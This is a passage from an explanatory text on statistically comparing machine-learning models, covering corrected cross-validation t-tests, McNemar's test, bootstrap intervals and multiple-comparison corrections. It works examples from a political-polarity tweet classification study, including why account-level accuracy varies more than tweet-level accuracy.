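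The ordinary paired t-test had a false positive rate of about 19 per cent with ten-fold cross-validation, across 420 combinations of data set, sample size, noise level and tuning method. Repeating the cross-validation 30 times raised the rate to 77 per cent, because each repetition adds ten more differences that the test treats as new evidence, although the data are the same. Testing the errors on individual examples, instead of one average per fold, also raised the rate, from 24 to 38 per cent on one data set.

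Zeng and colleagues also examined 210 studies in leading journals that compared models using a clearly described test on fold scores. In 204 of them (97 per cent), the test ignored the dependence between folds. The researchers add that the findings may still be correct, since a large difference can pass a stricter test.

The corrected test did much better in the simulations, but its false-positive rate was still significantly above 5 per cent in 19 per cent of the scenarios with five folds and in 44 per cent with ten. Under a second way of simulating the data, this excess disappeared. The test's weakness is its assumption that the correlation between splits equals the test fraction. It gives too many false positives if the true correlation is higher, and misses real differences if it is lower.

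*TRIAGE*, a review of how to evaluate clinical AI models, also warns against the ordinary paired t-test with k-fold cross-validation and suggests Dietterich's 5 × 2 test. This runs two-fold cross-validation five times and divides a single difference by an estimate of spread from all ten:

t = d₁₁ / √[ (s₁² + … + s₅²)/5 ]

The numerator d₁₁ is the difference on one fold of the first repetition, and sᵢ² is the variance of the two differences in repetition i. The test kept false positives under control in simulations by Zeng and colleagues. But using only one of the ten differences in the numerator greatly reduces the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference.

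Zeng and colleagues propose a test, SHARP, which had about 28 percentage points more power on average. It splits the data at random into two halves and runs cross-validation in each. Because the halves share no examples, the average difference between the models in one half is independent of that in the other. Half the squared gap between these two averages, itself averaged over many repetitions, estimates their variance. Comparing results between repetitions then gives the correlation, for which the corrected test uses an assumed value.

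SHARP trains on less than half of the data, and which of two models performs better can depend on the size of the training set. With five folds, each repetition also takes ten training runs per model. The simulations used logistic regression, ridge regression and ensembles of decision trees, on at most 2,000 examples. They did not include fine-tuned language models, for which the correlation between splits may differ. The corrected t-test is the practical choice for a classifier that takes hours to train, since it needs no runs beyond the cross-validation itself.

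### Two pairs from the political-polarity study

Xiao and colleagues trained on 80 per cent of the tweets and tested on 10 per cent, so the test-to-training ratio in the correction is 1/8 and the correction divides t by 1.27. Because they do not report the paired differences, the calculations below assume five runs per model and no correlation between the two models' scores.

| Politicians' accounts | BERT minus Complete PEM | Complete PEM minus Polarized PEM |
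|---|---|---|
| Difference in mean accuracy | 0.0048 | 0.0074 |
| Ranges of one standard deviation | Overlap | Do not overlap |
| t, treating all runs as independent | 2.5 (p = 0.04) | 4.2 (p = 0.003) |
| t, corrected | 2.0 (p = 0.12) | 3.3 (p = 0.03) |
| Corrected 95% interval for the difference | −0.0020 to 0.0116 | 0.0011 to 0.0137 |

The overlapping pair looks significant until the correction, which also reduces the degrees of freedom to four. The pair without overlap remains significant.

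The correlation between the models' fold scores was not reported, and it could change one of these results. The corrected difference between BERT and Complete PEM would be significant if the two tended to score low on the same folds, with a correlation above about 0.52. Complete PEM's advantage over Polarized PEM would stay significant unless their correlation were below about −0.39, which is unlikely for two variants of one model. Five paired scores per model would have let readers calculate both correlations.

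The accuracies from the single-split experiment are consistent with a total of about 577 politicians. With that total, BERT misclassified about two accounts in an average fold, Complete PEM about five and Polarized PEM about nine. Scores that change in steps of one account, so close to the maximum, are not normally distributed, which is another reason the p-values are rough. Most politicians also appear in every fold, so the test is weak evidence of how the models would rank on other politicians.

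### When the comparison is less stable than the models

An interval that works for each model alone can fail for the difference between them. Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2025), in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, studied the pooled interval from cross-validation, which is valid for the average performance of the fitted models if the method is stable. For a comparison, they show, the effect of changing one training example has to be small relative to the variation in the difference itself:

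relative instability = n × γ / σ²

Here n is the size of each training set. γ measures how much the difference between the models' errors on a new example shifts when one training example changes, and σ² is the variance of the expected difference across test examples. The proof that the interval is valid requires this quantity to approach zero as n grows.

Bayle and colleagues compared two Lasso models with slightly different settings. The Lasso is a form of linear regression that sets small coefficients to exactly zero. As the data grew, the models' predictions became more alike, and σ² shrank in proportion to 1/n². The relative instability would have approached zero only if γ had shrunk faster than 1/n³. But γ shrank no faster than 1/(n²√n), so the relative instability grew at least as fast as √n. This may be because one training example can decide whether a coefficient is zero. That example's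 effect on either model's accuracy is slight, but it can be large relative to the small difference between the models.

In simulations with up to 100,000 examples, the intervals for a single Lasso model's error contained the true value about as often as intended, but the intervals for the difference in error between two models missed the true difference far too often. More data did not help. In the same setting, ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without setting them to zero, gave stable comparisons.

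A safer interval for the difference needs only a valid interval for each model. A researcher calculates a 97.5 per cent interval for both, then subtracts the second model's upper end from the first's lower end, and the second's lower end from the first's upper end. If the intervals are 0.83 to 0.85 and 0.81 to 0.83, the difference lies between 0.00 and 0.04 with at least 95 per cent confidence. This is a valid but very cautious form of the overlap rule. Because it ignores the correlation between the models, the interval can be much wider than one from paired differences.

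Bayle and colleagues' proofs cover the Lasso and a close relative on idealised data, and they make no claim about other methods. The proofs therefore don't show whether comparisons of fine-tuned classifiers are unstable. The risk of instability is greatest when the models are nearly the same, such as one network trained with two learning rates. In such cases, a lead that also appears on a separate data set is more trustworthy than a small p-value from cross-validation.

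### Two trained models and one test set

A developer choosing between two finished models doesn't need to know how other seeds would have turned out. McNemar's test uses only the test cases on which the models disagree. Let b be the number that only Model A gets right and c the number that only Model B gets right. If the models are equally good, b and c should be about equal:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

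The difference is significant at the 5 per cent level if z is beyond ±1.96. Suppose A leads by 20 cases out of 1,000. If only A is right on 50 cases (b) and only B is right on 30 (c), z is 2.2 and the lead is significant. If b is 120 and c is 100, z is 1.3 and the lead is not significant. A leads by 2 percentage points in both examples, but chance tends to produce larger leads when the models disagree on more cases.

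When two models disagree on only a few items, an exact calculation that treats each disagreement as a coin toss replaces z. In the single-split experiment by Xiao and colleagues, BERT apparently misclassified two politicians' accounts and Complete PEM four. The p-value is smallest if BERT's two errors were among Complete PEM's four. In that case b is 2 and c is 0, and two coin tosses match half the time, so the p-value is at least 0.5. For Complete and Polarized PEM, with four and eight errors, it is at least 0.125. One split with 577 accounts can't separate the models in either pair.

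McNemar's test works for accuracy but not for F1. The paired bootstrap works for both:

1. Draw as many test cases as the test set contains, at random with replacement, keeping both models' answers to each case together.
2. Calculate both F1 scores on this sample and subtract them.
3. Repeat 10,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of the differences form the interval.

The 10,000 differences all come from resampling the same data. Zeng and colleagues warn that some researchers treat bootstrap samples as independent observations in a further test, which greatly increases false positives.

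Both methods assume that test cases are independent, but tweets by the same person are not. If the claim is about new accounts, the bootstrap should resample whole accounts.

A larger objection is that a significant result shows only that one trained model is better, which may be due to a lucky seed. O'Connell and Speiser note that formulas for a fixed model capture only the uncertainty from the evaluation examples. On the 127,143 test tweets of the political-polarity study, two models that disagree on 10 per cent of cases differ significantly if one leads by 0.17 points. The spread of Skip-Gram's tweet-level accuracy over the five folds was 0.26 points, which implies a typical gap of 0.37 points between two runs. McNemar's test would therefore probably find significant differences between many pairs of Skip-Gram runs.

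### Comparing whole distributions of scores

The t-tests compare means, but two methods with the same mean can carry different risks. One method dominates another stochastically if, for every score, its runs are at least as likely to exceed it. Real distributions often cross somewhere, so almost stochastic order measures how far they are from this ideal. It lines up the two methods' scores from lowest to highest and takes the squared gap at each position:

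ε = (squared gaps where A is lower) / (all squared gaps)

An ε of 0 means that A is at least as good as B at every position, and an ε of 1 means that B is at least as good as A at every position. The test resamples the runs to get an upper confidence limit for ε. A counts as better if that limit is below 0.5, or below a stricter threshold such as 0.2.

The two invented models from the discussion of results tables both have an accuracy of 0.840 ± 0.016. Model A scored 0.820, 0.830, 0.840, 0.850 and 0.860. Model B scored 0.812 once and 0.847 four times. When the scores are paired from lowest to highest, A is ahead by 0.008, behind by 0.017 and 0.007, and ahead by 0.003 and 0.013. The squared gaps where A is behind make up 58 per cent of the total, so ε is 0.58 for A and 0.42 for B. The t-statistic is exactly zero because the means are equal. Almost stochastic order slightly favours B, but five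 runs could never establish that.

This method does not assume that scores are normally distributed, which is useful when some runs fail. However, it needs many runs, and ε is not in points of accuracy and does not show how much better the preferred model is. Squaring also gives one terrible run a great deal of weight. Scores from overlapping folds are not independent, which is a problem here as it is in a t-test.

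### Why a non-significant result does not show equality

The corrected interval for BERT's lead over Complete PEM runs from −0.0020 to 0.0116, so the data are compatible with Complete PEM being better by about one account or BERT being better by about seven. Calling the models equal because the difference is not significant would ignore most of that range. Zeng and colleagues similarly note that a non-significant result with a wide interval may reflect a lack of power.

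To claim that two models are equal for practical purposes, a researcher first has to choose a range of differences too small to matter. A Bayesian comparison then gives the probability that the true difference lies within that range. If all differences seem about equally plausible beforehand, the posterior distribution of the true difference is a t distribution centred on the observed difference, with the corrected standard error as its scale. The table uses two possible ranges, under the same assumptions as before.

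| Comparison | Zone | First model better | Practically equal | Second model better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and Complete PEM | ±0.5 points | 47% | 52% | 1% |
| BERT and Complete PEM | ±1 point | 5% | 95% | under 1% |
| Complete and Polarized PEM | ±0.5 points | 83% | 17% | under 1% |
| Complete and Polarized PEM | ±1 point | 16% | 84% | under 1% |

Complete PEM's lead over Polarized PEM is significant but probably smaller than one point, or about six accounts. BERT and Complete PEM are very likely equal in practice under the wider zone, but the question is open under the narrower one. Researchers have to choose the zone before seeing the scores, because choosing it afterward would let them get the answer they prefer. Like the corrected t-test, the calculation also depends on normality and on the assumed correlation between splits.

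### How often a real difference goes unnoticed

With few runs, most tests miss moderate differences. If two models truly differ by one standard deviation of their scores, a t-test on independent runs detects the difference 16 per cent of the time with three runs per model, 29 per cent with five, 56 per cent with ten and 87 per cent with 20.

Low power also tends to exaggerate the differences that reach significance. With five runs per model, an observed difference must exceed about 1.46 standard deviations to be significant. If the true difference is 1.0 standard deviation, nearly every significant result overstates it by almost half or more. A follow-up study will then tend to find a smaller effect, even if both studies were done correctly.

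Researchers can increase statistical power by adding independent runs, using the same splits for both models, or collecting more data. More repetitions on the same data help much less, because the corrected variance stays above a minimum no matter how many are run.

### Comparing many models

Eight models form 28 pairs. If all eight were equally good, testing every pair at the 5 per cent level would still produce 1.4 significant differences on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/28 = 0.0018. With five folds, and so four degrees of freedom, t would have to exceed about 7.4 for a difference to be significant. Even for the two comparisons worked above, the threshold would be 0.025, and the p-value of 0.03 for Complete and Polarized PEM would be slightly above it.

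Holm's method is slightly less strict than the Bonferroni correction and controls the same risk. For 28 comparisons, it checks the smallest p-value against 0.05/28, the next against 0.05/27, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. A better remedy is for a researcher who proposes a new model to choose one or two comparisons in advance, such as the new model against the strongest existing one, and report the rest of the table without significance tests.

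Results on several data sets are stronger evidence than a smaller p-value on one. With two to five data sets, Zeng and colleagues advise running a valid test on each and checking whether the same model wins. With more than five, they recommend the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and compares the wins with the losses. A model that wins on all of five data sets still has a p-value of 2/2⁵ = 0.063, while one that wins on all of six has 2/2⁶ = 0.031. The test remains weak with fewer than ten data sets.

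Significance tests on very few runs are still common. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to tell from a language model's internal activity whether an answer is correct. They used three seeds, which also changed the splits. They report that all key comparisons with output-based measures of uncertainty were significant in paired t-tests across seeds, after a Bonferroni correction.

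Three paired differences leave two degrees of freedom. If there was one comparison for each of the 11 language models, t would have to exceed about 15 to pass the corrected threshold, which requires a mean difference 8.5 times the standard deviation of the differences. Some of the gaps were very large, however. For the small model GPT-2, the area under the ROC curve was 0.80 for the classifier and 0.51 for one of the uncertainty measures, and for ten of the 11 models the classifier's score varied by less than 0.02 between seeds. A gap of that size would be convincing without any test, but three seeds would have provided almost no evidence for a lead of one or two points.

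## Why account-level scores can be less stable than tweet-level scores

Throughout the political-polarity table, account-level accuracy varies more than tweet-level accuracy. Much of the difference arises because there are far fewer accounts than tweets. Each model is tested on about 127,000 tweets written by fewer than 600 politicians, so one misclassified account changes account-level accuracy about as much as 220 misclassified tweets change tweet-level accuracy.

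### How many accounts the study tests

Accuracy on N accounts is always a whole number divided by N, so a reader can use the printed accuracies to infer N. In the single-split experiment, Xiao and colleagues report account-level accuracies of 0.9965 for BERT, 0.9844 for BERTweet and 0.9931 for Complete PEM, which correspond to 575/577, 568/577 and 573/577. Seven of the eight models' accuracies match a multiple of 1/577 to four decimals, and GloVe's is off by one in the last digit. Only five would match with 576 accounts, and only four with 578. A random number has about a 6 per cent chance of matching, so seven matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

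The total of 577 is still inferred, and it may differ slightly between folds. It is below the 585 legislators' accounts in the study, perhaps because the researchers scored only politicians who had a party affiliation and at least one tweet in the test part. *Do We Trust What They Say or What They Do?* (2024) reports 586 labelled politicians for TIMME, the existing collection that supplied the unobserved accounts.

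With 577 accounts, misclassifying one more lowers accuracy by 0.0017. BERT's account-level spread of 0.0034 therefore corresponds to about two accounts, while its tweet-level spread of 0.0006 corresponds to about 76 tweets.

### A yardstick for the spread

Suppose a developer retrains a model many times and tests it on the same N accounts each time. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a run gets account i right and 0 if it doesn't, and let qᵢ be the share of runs that get it right. Accuracy is the average of the Cᵢ. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, split its variance into two parts:

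Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) × Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) + (2/N²) × (sum of Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ) over all pairs)

The covariances in the second part are zero if the accounts change independently. The first part can be rewritten with p, the average of the qᵢ, which is also the mean accuracy:

(1/N²) × Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) = [p(1 − p) − Var(q)] / N

Var(q) is the variance of the qᵢ across accounts, and it is large when some accounts are nearly always right and others nearly always wrong. Since it can't be negative, the true spread for independent changes is at most

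√[p(1 − p)/N]

Earlier, this formula gave the sampling noise of one model on a fresh test set. Here the test accounts stay the same, and the formula gives a ceiling on the spread across runs. A spread measured from a few runs can exceed the ceiling by chance, but a clear excess means that accounts tend to change together.

As an invented example, take 600 accounts. Every run gets 500 right and 60 wrong, and the other 40 are borderline, each right in half of the runs. The mean accuracy is 520/600 = 0.867, and the yardstick is 0.014. The actual spread depends on how the 40 borderline accounts change:

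| Borderline accounts | Spread of accuracy |
|---|---|
| All change independently | 0.005 |
| All 40 are right in the same runs | 0.033 |
| 20 are right exactly when the other 20 are wrong | 0 |

Only the spread in the second row exceeds the yardstick. In the third row the accounts also change together, but the gains cancel the losses, so accuracy stays the same even though 40 answers change. A spread below the yardstick therefore doesn't show that accounts change independently.

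The ceiling on variance, p(1 − p)/N, is often well above the real value. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, changing only the seed. The ceiling was about 2.5 times the measured variance in accuracy. For two-category tasks, he derives a closer estimate, (1 − p)/(2N), for models that are all about equally good. It assumes that if 30 per cent of runs put a group of cases in one category, about 30 per cent of that group belong there. Two runs then disagree as often as one run is wrong, so the estimate is the earlier formula for disagreeing runs, d/(2m), with the error rate as d. It closely matched the measured variance on 511 two-category tasks made from CIFAR-10. The assumption may fail on unfamiliar data, so the higher ceiling is safer for detecting excess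 variance.

Zhou, Nie and colleagues measured both parts of the variance in BERT's accuracy on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives the square root of each part, in percentage points.

| Test set | Total spread | Examples changing separately | Examples changing together |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI-m (standard) | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| HANS (built to test grammar) | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
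| STR-NU (built to test numbers) | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 |

On HANS, single examples contributed even less variance than on the standard test. But its sentences were generated from templates, and models tended to get whole groups of examples from the same template right or wrong in the same runs. Zhou, Nie and colleagues recommend reporting both sources of variance alongside the total. This requires each run's answer to each example, which most studies don't publish, whereas the yardstick can be calculated from just the mean accuracy and the number of cases.

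### The politicians' half of the table

The table compares the yardstick with the spreads that Xiao and colleagues report for politicians, using 127,143 tweets and 577 accounts.

| Model | Tweets: yardstick | Tweets: spread | Accounts: yardstick | Accounts: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-Gram | 0.0012 | 0.0026 | 0.0134 | 0.0113 |
| GloVe | 0.0013 | 0.0039 | 0.0146 | 0.0205 |
| BERT | 0.0010 | 0.0006 | 0.0025 | 0.0034 |
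| BERTweet | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0054 | 0.0077 |
| Polarized PEM, no attention | 0.0012 | 0.0011 | 0.0069 | 0.0244 |
| Complete PEM, no attention | 0.0011 | 0.0009 | 0.0058 | 0.0169 |
| Polarized PEM | 0.0010 | 0.0007 | 0.0052 | 0.0030 |
| Complete PEM | 0.0010 | 0.0006 | 0.0038 | 0.0026 |

Each fold tests on new tweets, so the formula gives the expected sampling noise in tweet-level scores, and any training variance adds to it. The accounts are nearly the same in every fold, so for account-level scores the formula gives an upper limit on the spread from independent changes.

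For BERT, having fewer accounts than tweets is enough to explain why account-level scores vary more. Based on the number of cases, the expected spread is 0.0010 for tweets and 0.0025 for accounts, and the reported spreads are 0.0006 and 0.0034. If the true spread for accounts were 0.0025, five runs would still produce a spread of 0.0034 or more about 12 per cent of the time.

If BERT were equally accurate on both, the binomial standard error for accounts would be about 15 times the one for tweets, since there are about 220 tweets per account and √220 is 14.8. It is only 2.6 times as large because BERT classifies almost every account correctly, and p(1 − p) shrinks as p approaches 1. Averaging each account's tweets therefore raises the spread by reducing the number of cases, but also lowers it by removing most of the errors.

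The number of cases can't explain the account-level spreads of the two variants without attention, which are 3.6 and 2.9 times the yardstick. By chance alone, the spread across five runs would rarely exceed about 1.5 times the yardstick. One bad run could be responsible. For example, four runs at 0.983 and one at 0.928 would give Polarized PEM without attention almost exactly its reported mean and spread. Even so, that gap of 0.055 is more than 30 accounts, and that many are unlikely to go wrong in the same run without a common cause.

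Skip-Gram and GloVe show the opposite pattern, with a clear excess on tweets and none on accounts. Their runs probably produced classifiers that really differed in how well they classified politicians' tweets.

### What averaging cannot remove

A common cause can come from the way the researchers score an account, which is to compare its tweets' average score with a threshold (zero for the PEM models). In a simple model, each tweet's score is a sum of three terms:

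tweet score = u + w + b

Here u is the account's typical score, w is how far this tweet departs from it, and b is a shift that one training run adds to every tweet's score. A run might cause such a shift by giving slightly higher polarity numbers to many common words. (This b is different from the b in the earlier sum for a run's accuracy.)

The average over k tweets is u plus the average of the w terms plus b. If the w terms are independent with a standard deviation of 2, their average over 220 tweets has a standard deviation of 2/√220 ≈ 0.13. Averaging does not reduce the shift b, because it is the same in every tweet.

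The effect of b on accuracy depends on how many cases lie close to the threshold. Let π₊ and π₋ be the shares of conservative and liberal cases. Let f₊ and f₋ be the densities of their scores before the shift, and F₊ and F₋ the shares of their scores below a given value. After a shift of b, a conservative case is right if its original score was above −b, and a liberal case is right if it was below −b. Accuracy is therefore

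A(b) = π₊[1 − F₊(−b)] + π₋F₋(−b)

The derivative of this with respect to b is π₊f₊(−b) − π₋f₋(−b). At b = 0 it becomes

dA/db = π₊f₊(0) − π₋f₋(0)

A small upward shift corrects the classification of conservative cases just below the threshold (the first term) and misclassifies liberal cases just below it (the second term). The formula holds for both tweets and accounts, but the densities differ. Tweet scores are usually spread widely, so few lie in any narrow band around zero. Account averages are packed more tightly, so if they are also close to zero, the same shift moves a larger share of them across the threshold.

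Suppose the typical scores of conservative accounts are normally distributed around +0.5 and those of liberal accounts around −0.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. Tweet scores vary around their account's typical score with a standard deviation of 2, and each account has enough tweets that the noise in its average is negligible. Conservatives make up 60 per cent of both accounts and tweets.

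Account scores then have a standard deviation of 0.5, and their density at zero is 0.484 for either side. Tweet scores have a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 2²) = 2.06 and a density of 0.188 at zero. The derivatives are

accounts: 0.6 × 0.484 − 0.4 × 0.484 = 0.097

tweets: 0.6 × 0.188 − 0.4 × 0.188 = 0.038

Accounts are about 2.6 times as sensitive as tweets, although the model is much better at classifying them, with 84 per cent right compared with 60 per cent of tweets. The derivative describes very small shifts only. The exact changes in accuracy for larger shifts, in percentage points, are:

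| Shift b | Accounts | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | −1.45 | −0.39 |
| −0.05 | −0.60 | −0.19 |
| +0.05 | +0.36 | +0.19 |
| +0.10 | +0.49 | +0.36 |

Downward shifts lower account accuracy more than upward shifts raise it, because account accuracy peaks at a shift of +0.10. With equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, the two terms of the derivative would cancel, so a shift of 0.10 in either direction would lower account accuracy by about half a point and tweet accuracy by only 0.01 points.

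Account labels can also change when no tweet's label does. Tweet-level accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold each score falls, but an account's average depends on the exact scores. BERT's scores run from 0 to 1, so a natural threshold is 0.5. Suppose an account has six tweets at 0.4 and four at 0.8. Its average is 0.56, which counts as conservative. If another run scores the last four tweets at 0.6 instead, the average drops to 0.48 and the account becomes liberal, though all ten tweets keep their labels. Many accounts could change this way if a run makes the model generally more or less confident about one side.

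Xiao and colleagues suggest that their models may do better than BERT and BERTweet on the unobserved accounts because PEM scores have no upper or lower limit, which lets a few extreme tweets reveal an account's leaning. Those tweets also have a large influence on the account's average, and that influence could vary from run to run.

### The accounts never used in training

The unobserved accounts are a cleaner test of shared changes because the test set stays the same, so all of the spread comes from retraining. Some of that spread may still be due to chance differences in which accounts each run gets wrong, since equally good models can make different mistakes.

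The number of these accounts is uncertain. The description of the data gives 2,975, and *Do We Trust What They Say or What They Do?* gives 2,976 for the same collection. But in a later experiment Xiao and colleagues divide the non-politicians into two groups of 1,293, which makes 2,586. Some accounts may have dropped out because the researchers kept only tweets from 2020. Neither total fits the printed accuracies exactly. For instance, no whole number of accounts out of 2,975 or 2,586 gives Skip-Gram's single-split accuracy of 0.6660 when rounded to four decimals. The table uses 2,975, but the choice hardly matters for the yardstick, which would be 7 per cent higher with the smaller total.

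| Model | Accuracy | Yardstick | Spread | Spread divided by yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-Gram | 0.6561 | 0.0087 | 0.0053 | 0.6 |
| GloVe | 0.6387 | 0.0088 | 0.0073 | 0.8 |
| BERT | 0.7182 | 0.0082 | 0.0078 | 0.9 |
| BERTweet | 0.7752 | 0.0077 | 0.0176 | 2.3 |
| Polarized PEM, no attention | 0.8062 | 0.0072 | 0.0191 | 2.6 |
| Complete PEM, no attention | 0.8467 | 0.0066 | 0.0177 | 2.7 |
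| Polarized PEM | 0.8463 | 0.0066 | 0.0063 | 1.0 |
| Complete PEM | 0.8550 | 0.0065 | 0.0075 | 1.2 |

BERTweet's spread is about 52 accounts, more than twice the yardstick. If the table summarizes five runs with normally distributed scores, the 95 per cent interval for the true spread starts at 0.0105, which is still above the yardstick. Chance would be a reasonable explanation only if the study had scored fewer than about 1,300 accounts. Even a weak link between the accounts' changes can produce this spread, because almost 3,000 accounts form more than four million pairs. An average correlation of about 0.0014 between accounts is enough.

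BERT and Skip-Gram are not above the yardstick, so their account-level spreads are compatible with accounts changing independently. The models without attention are above it again, as they were on politicians, possibly because training fits the attention-weighted average to the threshold at zero. If the researchers then scored the same trained model with a plain average, training would not have centred that average, and it could drift between runs. The published results are not enough to confirm this.

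A uniform shift is a less convincing explanation for BERTweet, whose tweet-level accuracy and F1 on these accounts have spreads of only 0.0006 and 0.0005. A shift that moved many tweets across the threshold in one direction could leave accuracy unchanged if the gains and losses cancelled, but it would usually change the F1 of a single category. BERTweet's runs may instead have differed in how extreme their scores were, which affects the account averages without moving many tweets across the threshold.

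For Complete PEM, the tweet-level scores give clearer evidence of shared changes than the account-level scores do. The tweet-level spread is 0.0030, which independent changes could produce only if the test set had no more than about 25,000 tweets, or eight or nine per account. The test set was probably much larger, because the researchers had up to 3,200 recent tweets from each account and kept those from 2020. The account-level spread is 0.0075, which is 2.5 times the tweet-level spread and close to the ratio of 2.6 in the invented example. A shared shift could therefore explain both spreads, even though the account-level spread is barely above the yardstick.

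Larger training variance on these accounts would fit what Jordan found when test data differ from training data. He estimated the variance in true performance by subtracting the part due to separate changes:

training variance = [N/(N − 1)] × [Var(accuracy) − (1/N²) × Σ vᵢ]

Here vᵢ is the variance of the result on case i across runs. In his main CIFAR-10 experiment, accuracy had a spread of 0.149 points, and independent changes in the results on individual cases would alone produce a spread of 0.145. The estimated spread in true performance was only 0.033 points, so the networks were almost equally good. He then trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their estimated spread in true performance was 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of objects.

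Tweets by politicians also differ from tweets by ordinary users. Xiao and colleagues trained BERT to tell the two groups apart, with an accuracy of 0.759. But different test data don't always increase the spread. Skip-Gram's tweet-level spread fell from 0.0026 on politicians to 0.0007 on the unobserved accounts, and GloVe's fell from 0.0039 to 0.0009. Sampling noise can explain only a small part of either drop.

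The type of model matters too. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on the sentence-pair task MRPC. The smaller version's test scores had a spread of 0.80 points, while the estimated spread in its true performance was 0.21 points. For the larger version, which is prone to failed runs, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Anyone who saves each run's answer for each account can make the same calculation for a political classifier, although five runs would give only a rough estimate.

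### When account-level scores are steadier

Account-level scores can also be the more stable ones. If cases change independently and each account has k tweets, the yardstick is lower for accounts when

p_A(1 − p_A) < p_T(1 − p_T)/k

where p_A is the accuracy on accounts and p_T the accuracy on tweets. Averaging has to remove errors faster than it reduces the number of cases. Take 1,000 accounts with five tweets each, and suppose the model is right on 90 per cent of tweets, with independent errors. A majority vote then gets 99.1 per cent of accounts right. The yardstick is 0.0042 for tweets and 0.0029 for accounts, so accounts are steadier.

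BERT could hardly meet this condition on the politicians. With 220 tweets per account, its account-level accuracy would have to exceed 0.9994, but a single error among 577 accounts lowers accuracy to 0.9983.

When variation comes mainly from a shared shift, how far the accounts are from the threshold matters more than how many there are. The table repeats the invented example with the two groups of accounts further apart and everything else unchanged.

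| Typical account scores | Tweets right | Accounts right | Sensitivity of accounts relative to tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.50 | 60% | 84% | 2.6 |
| ±0.87 | 66% | 96% | 1.0 |
| ±1.00 | 69% | 98% | 0.6 |
| ±1.50 | 77% | 99.9% | 0.06 |

In this example, a small shift affects accounts less than tweets once the model classifies more than about 96 per cent of accounts correctly. That may be why Polarized and Complete PEM stay below the yardstick on politicians, where they classify more than 98 per cent of accounts correctly. The 96 per cent threshold would differ for other distributions of scores.

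Developers can remove much of a shared shift by using validation accounts to choose a new threshold in each run. If all scores rise by 0.1, the best threshold also rises by 0.1. Small remaining shifts have almost no effect on accuracy, because the two terms of the derivative cancel at the threshold with the highest accuracy. The validation accounts must resemble the test accounts and be numerous enough, since a threshold chosen from a few dozen accounts would vary from run to run.

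The developer also has to choose the threshold by account-level accuracy. In the first invented example, setting the threshold to −1.72 maximises tweet-level accuracy, raising it from 60 to 63 per cent. But the model then classifies nearly every account as conservative, and account-level accuracy falls from 84 to 60 per cent.

Account-level scores can also be more stable than tweet-level scores when a few people write most of the tweets. Suppose one account wrote 20 per cent of the test tweets, and 30 per cent of that account's tweets go from right to wrong in a new training run. Tweet-level accuracy falls by 6 points, but the account-level score loses at most one account, or 0.2 points if there are 500 accounts.

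## Splitting by tweet or by account

When researchers split tweets at random, the same accounts end up in both the training and test sets. In the political-polarity study, an average politician has about 1,760 tweets in the training set and 220 in the test set. Even an account with only five tweets would be missing from the training set in one split out of 3,000. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge in a table caption that the training set never includes the test tweets but does include other tweets by the same accounts.

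The overlap can raise scores because each tweet's label is its author's party, so a model that can identify the author can predict the label whatever the tweet is about. Hashtags can help identify the author. The five tokens that PEM scored as most conservative include #va10, #ia03 and #wa04, which refer to electoral districts. If one representative often uses such a hashtag, it helps the model classify that person's other tweets, but it is almost useless for tweets by someone who isn't in the training data.

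The spread over folds cannot show this advantage. Suppose recognising authors adds about four points to accuracy in every fold, since every fold tests on familiar authors. The mean then rises by about four points, while the standard deviation stays about the same.

### BERT's drop on unfamiliar accounts

BERT's account-level accuracy is 0.9963 ± 0.0034 on the politicians and 0.7182 ± 0.0078 on the accounts never used in training. The drop of 27.8 points is about 36 times the larger of the two spreads. Skip-Gram loses 22.7 points, BERTweet 20.8 and Complete PEM 13.7. BERT ranks first of the eight models on politicians and sixth on the other accounts. Xiao and colleagues suggest that models with many parameters, such as BERT, may overfit. Overfitting means learning details of the training data that don't hold elsewhere, which would include authors' habits.

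But the unobserved accounts also belong to ordinary users, whose tweets BERT could usually distinguish from politicians' tweets. These accounts may have fewer tweets to average, too. The drop therefore reflects both unfamiliar authors and a different population.

Another result is consistent with author recognition but doesn't prove it. Xiao and colleagues trained classifiers on only the dimensions of the word representations not reserved for polarity. Complete PEM tries to remove political information from these dimensions, while Polarized PEM does not. On politicians, account-level accuracy was 0.8994 with Polarized PEM and 0.8111 with Complete PEM. On the unobserved accounts, this 8.8-point lead shrank to 0.7 (0.6624 and 0.6551). Polarized PEM's extra information helped almost only with politicians, either because the model had seen these particular people or because politicians share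 a vocabulary.

To separate the two causes, a researcher could train on 80 per cent of the politicians, hold back a tenth of their tweets, and test the same model on three sets:

| Test set | Author seen in training? | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back tweets of the training politicians | Yes | Politicians |
| Tweets of the other 20 per cent of politicians | No | Politicians |
| Tweets of the unobserved accounts | No | Ordinary users |

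The drop from the first row to the second measures the effect of author overlap, and the drop from the second to the third measures the effect of changing the population. If the accuracies were 0.996, 0.930 and 0.718, overlap would account for 6.6 of the 27.8 points. Every account should contribute the same number of tweets to its average, since averaging more tweets makes an account easier to classify. Each politician is unfamiliar in one of the five rotations and familiar in the other four, so the researcher can compare each politician's results with and without overlap. Xiao and colleagues have published their code and the politicians' data, so producing the first two rows takes only computing time.

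### The dispute over health data

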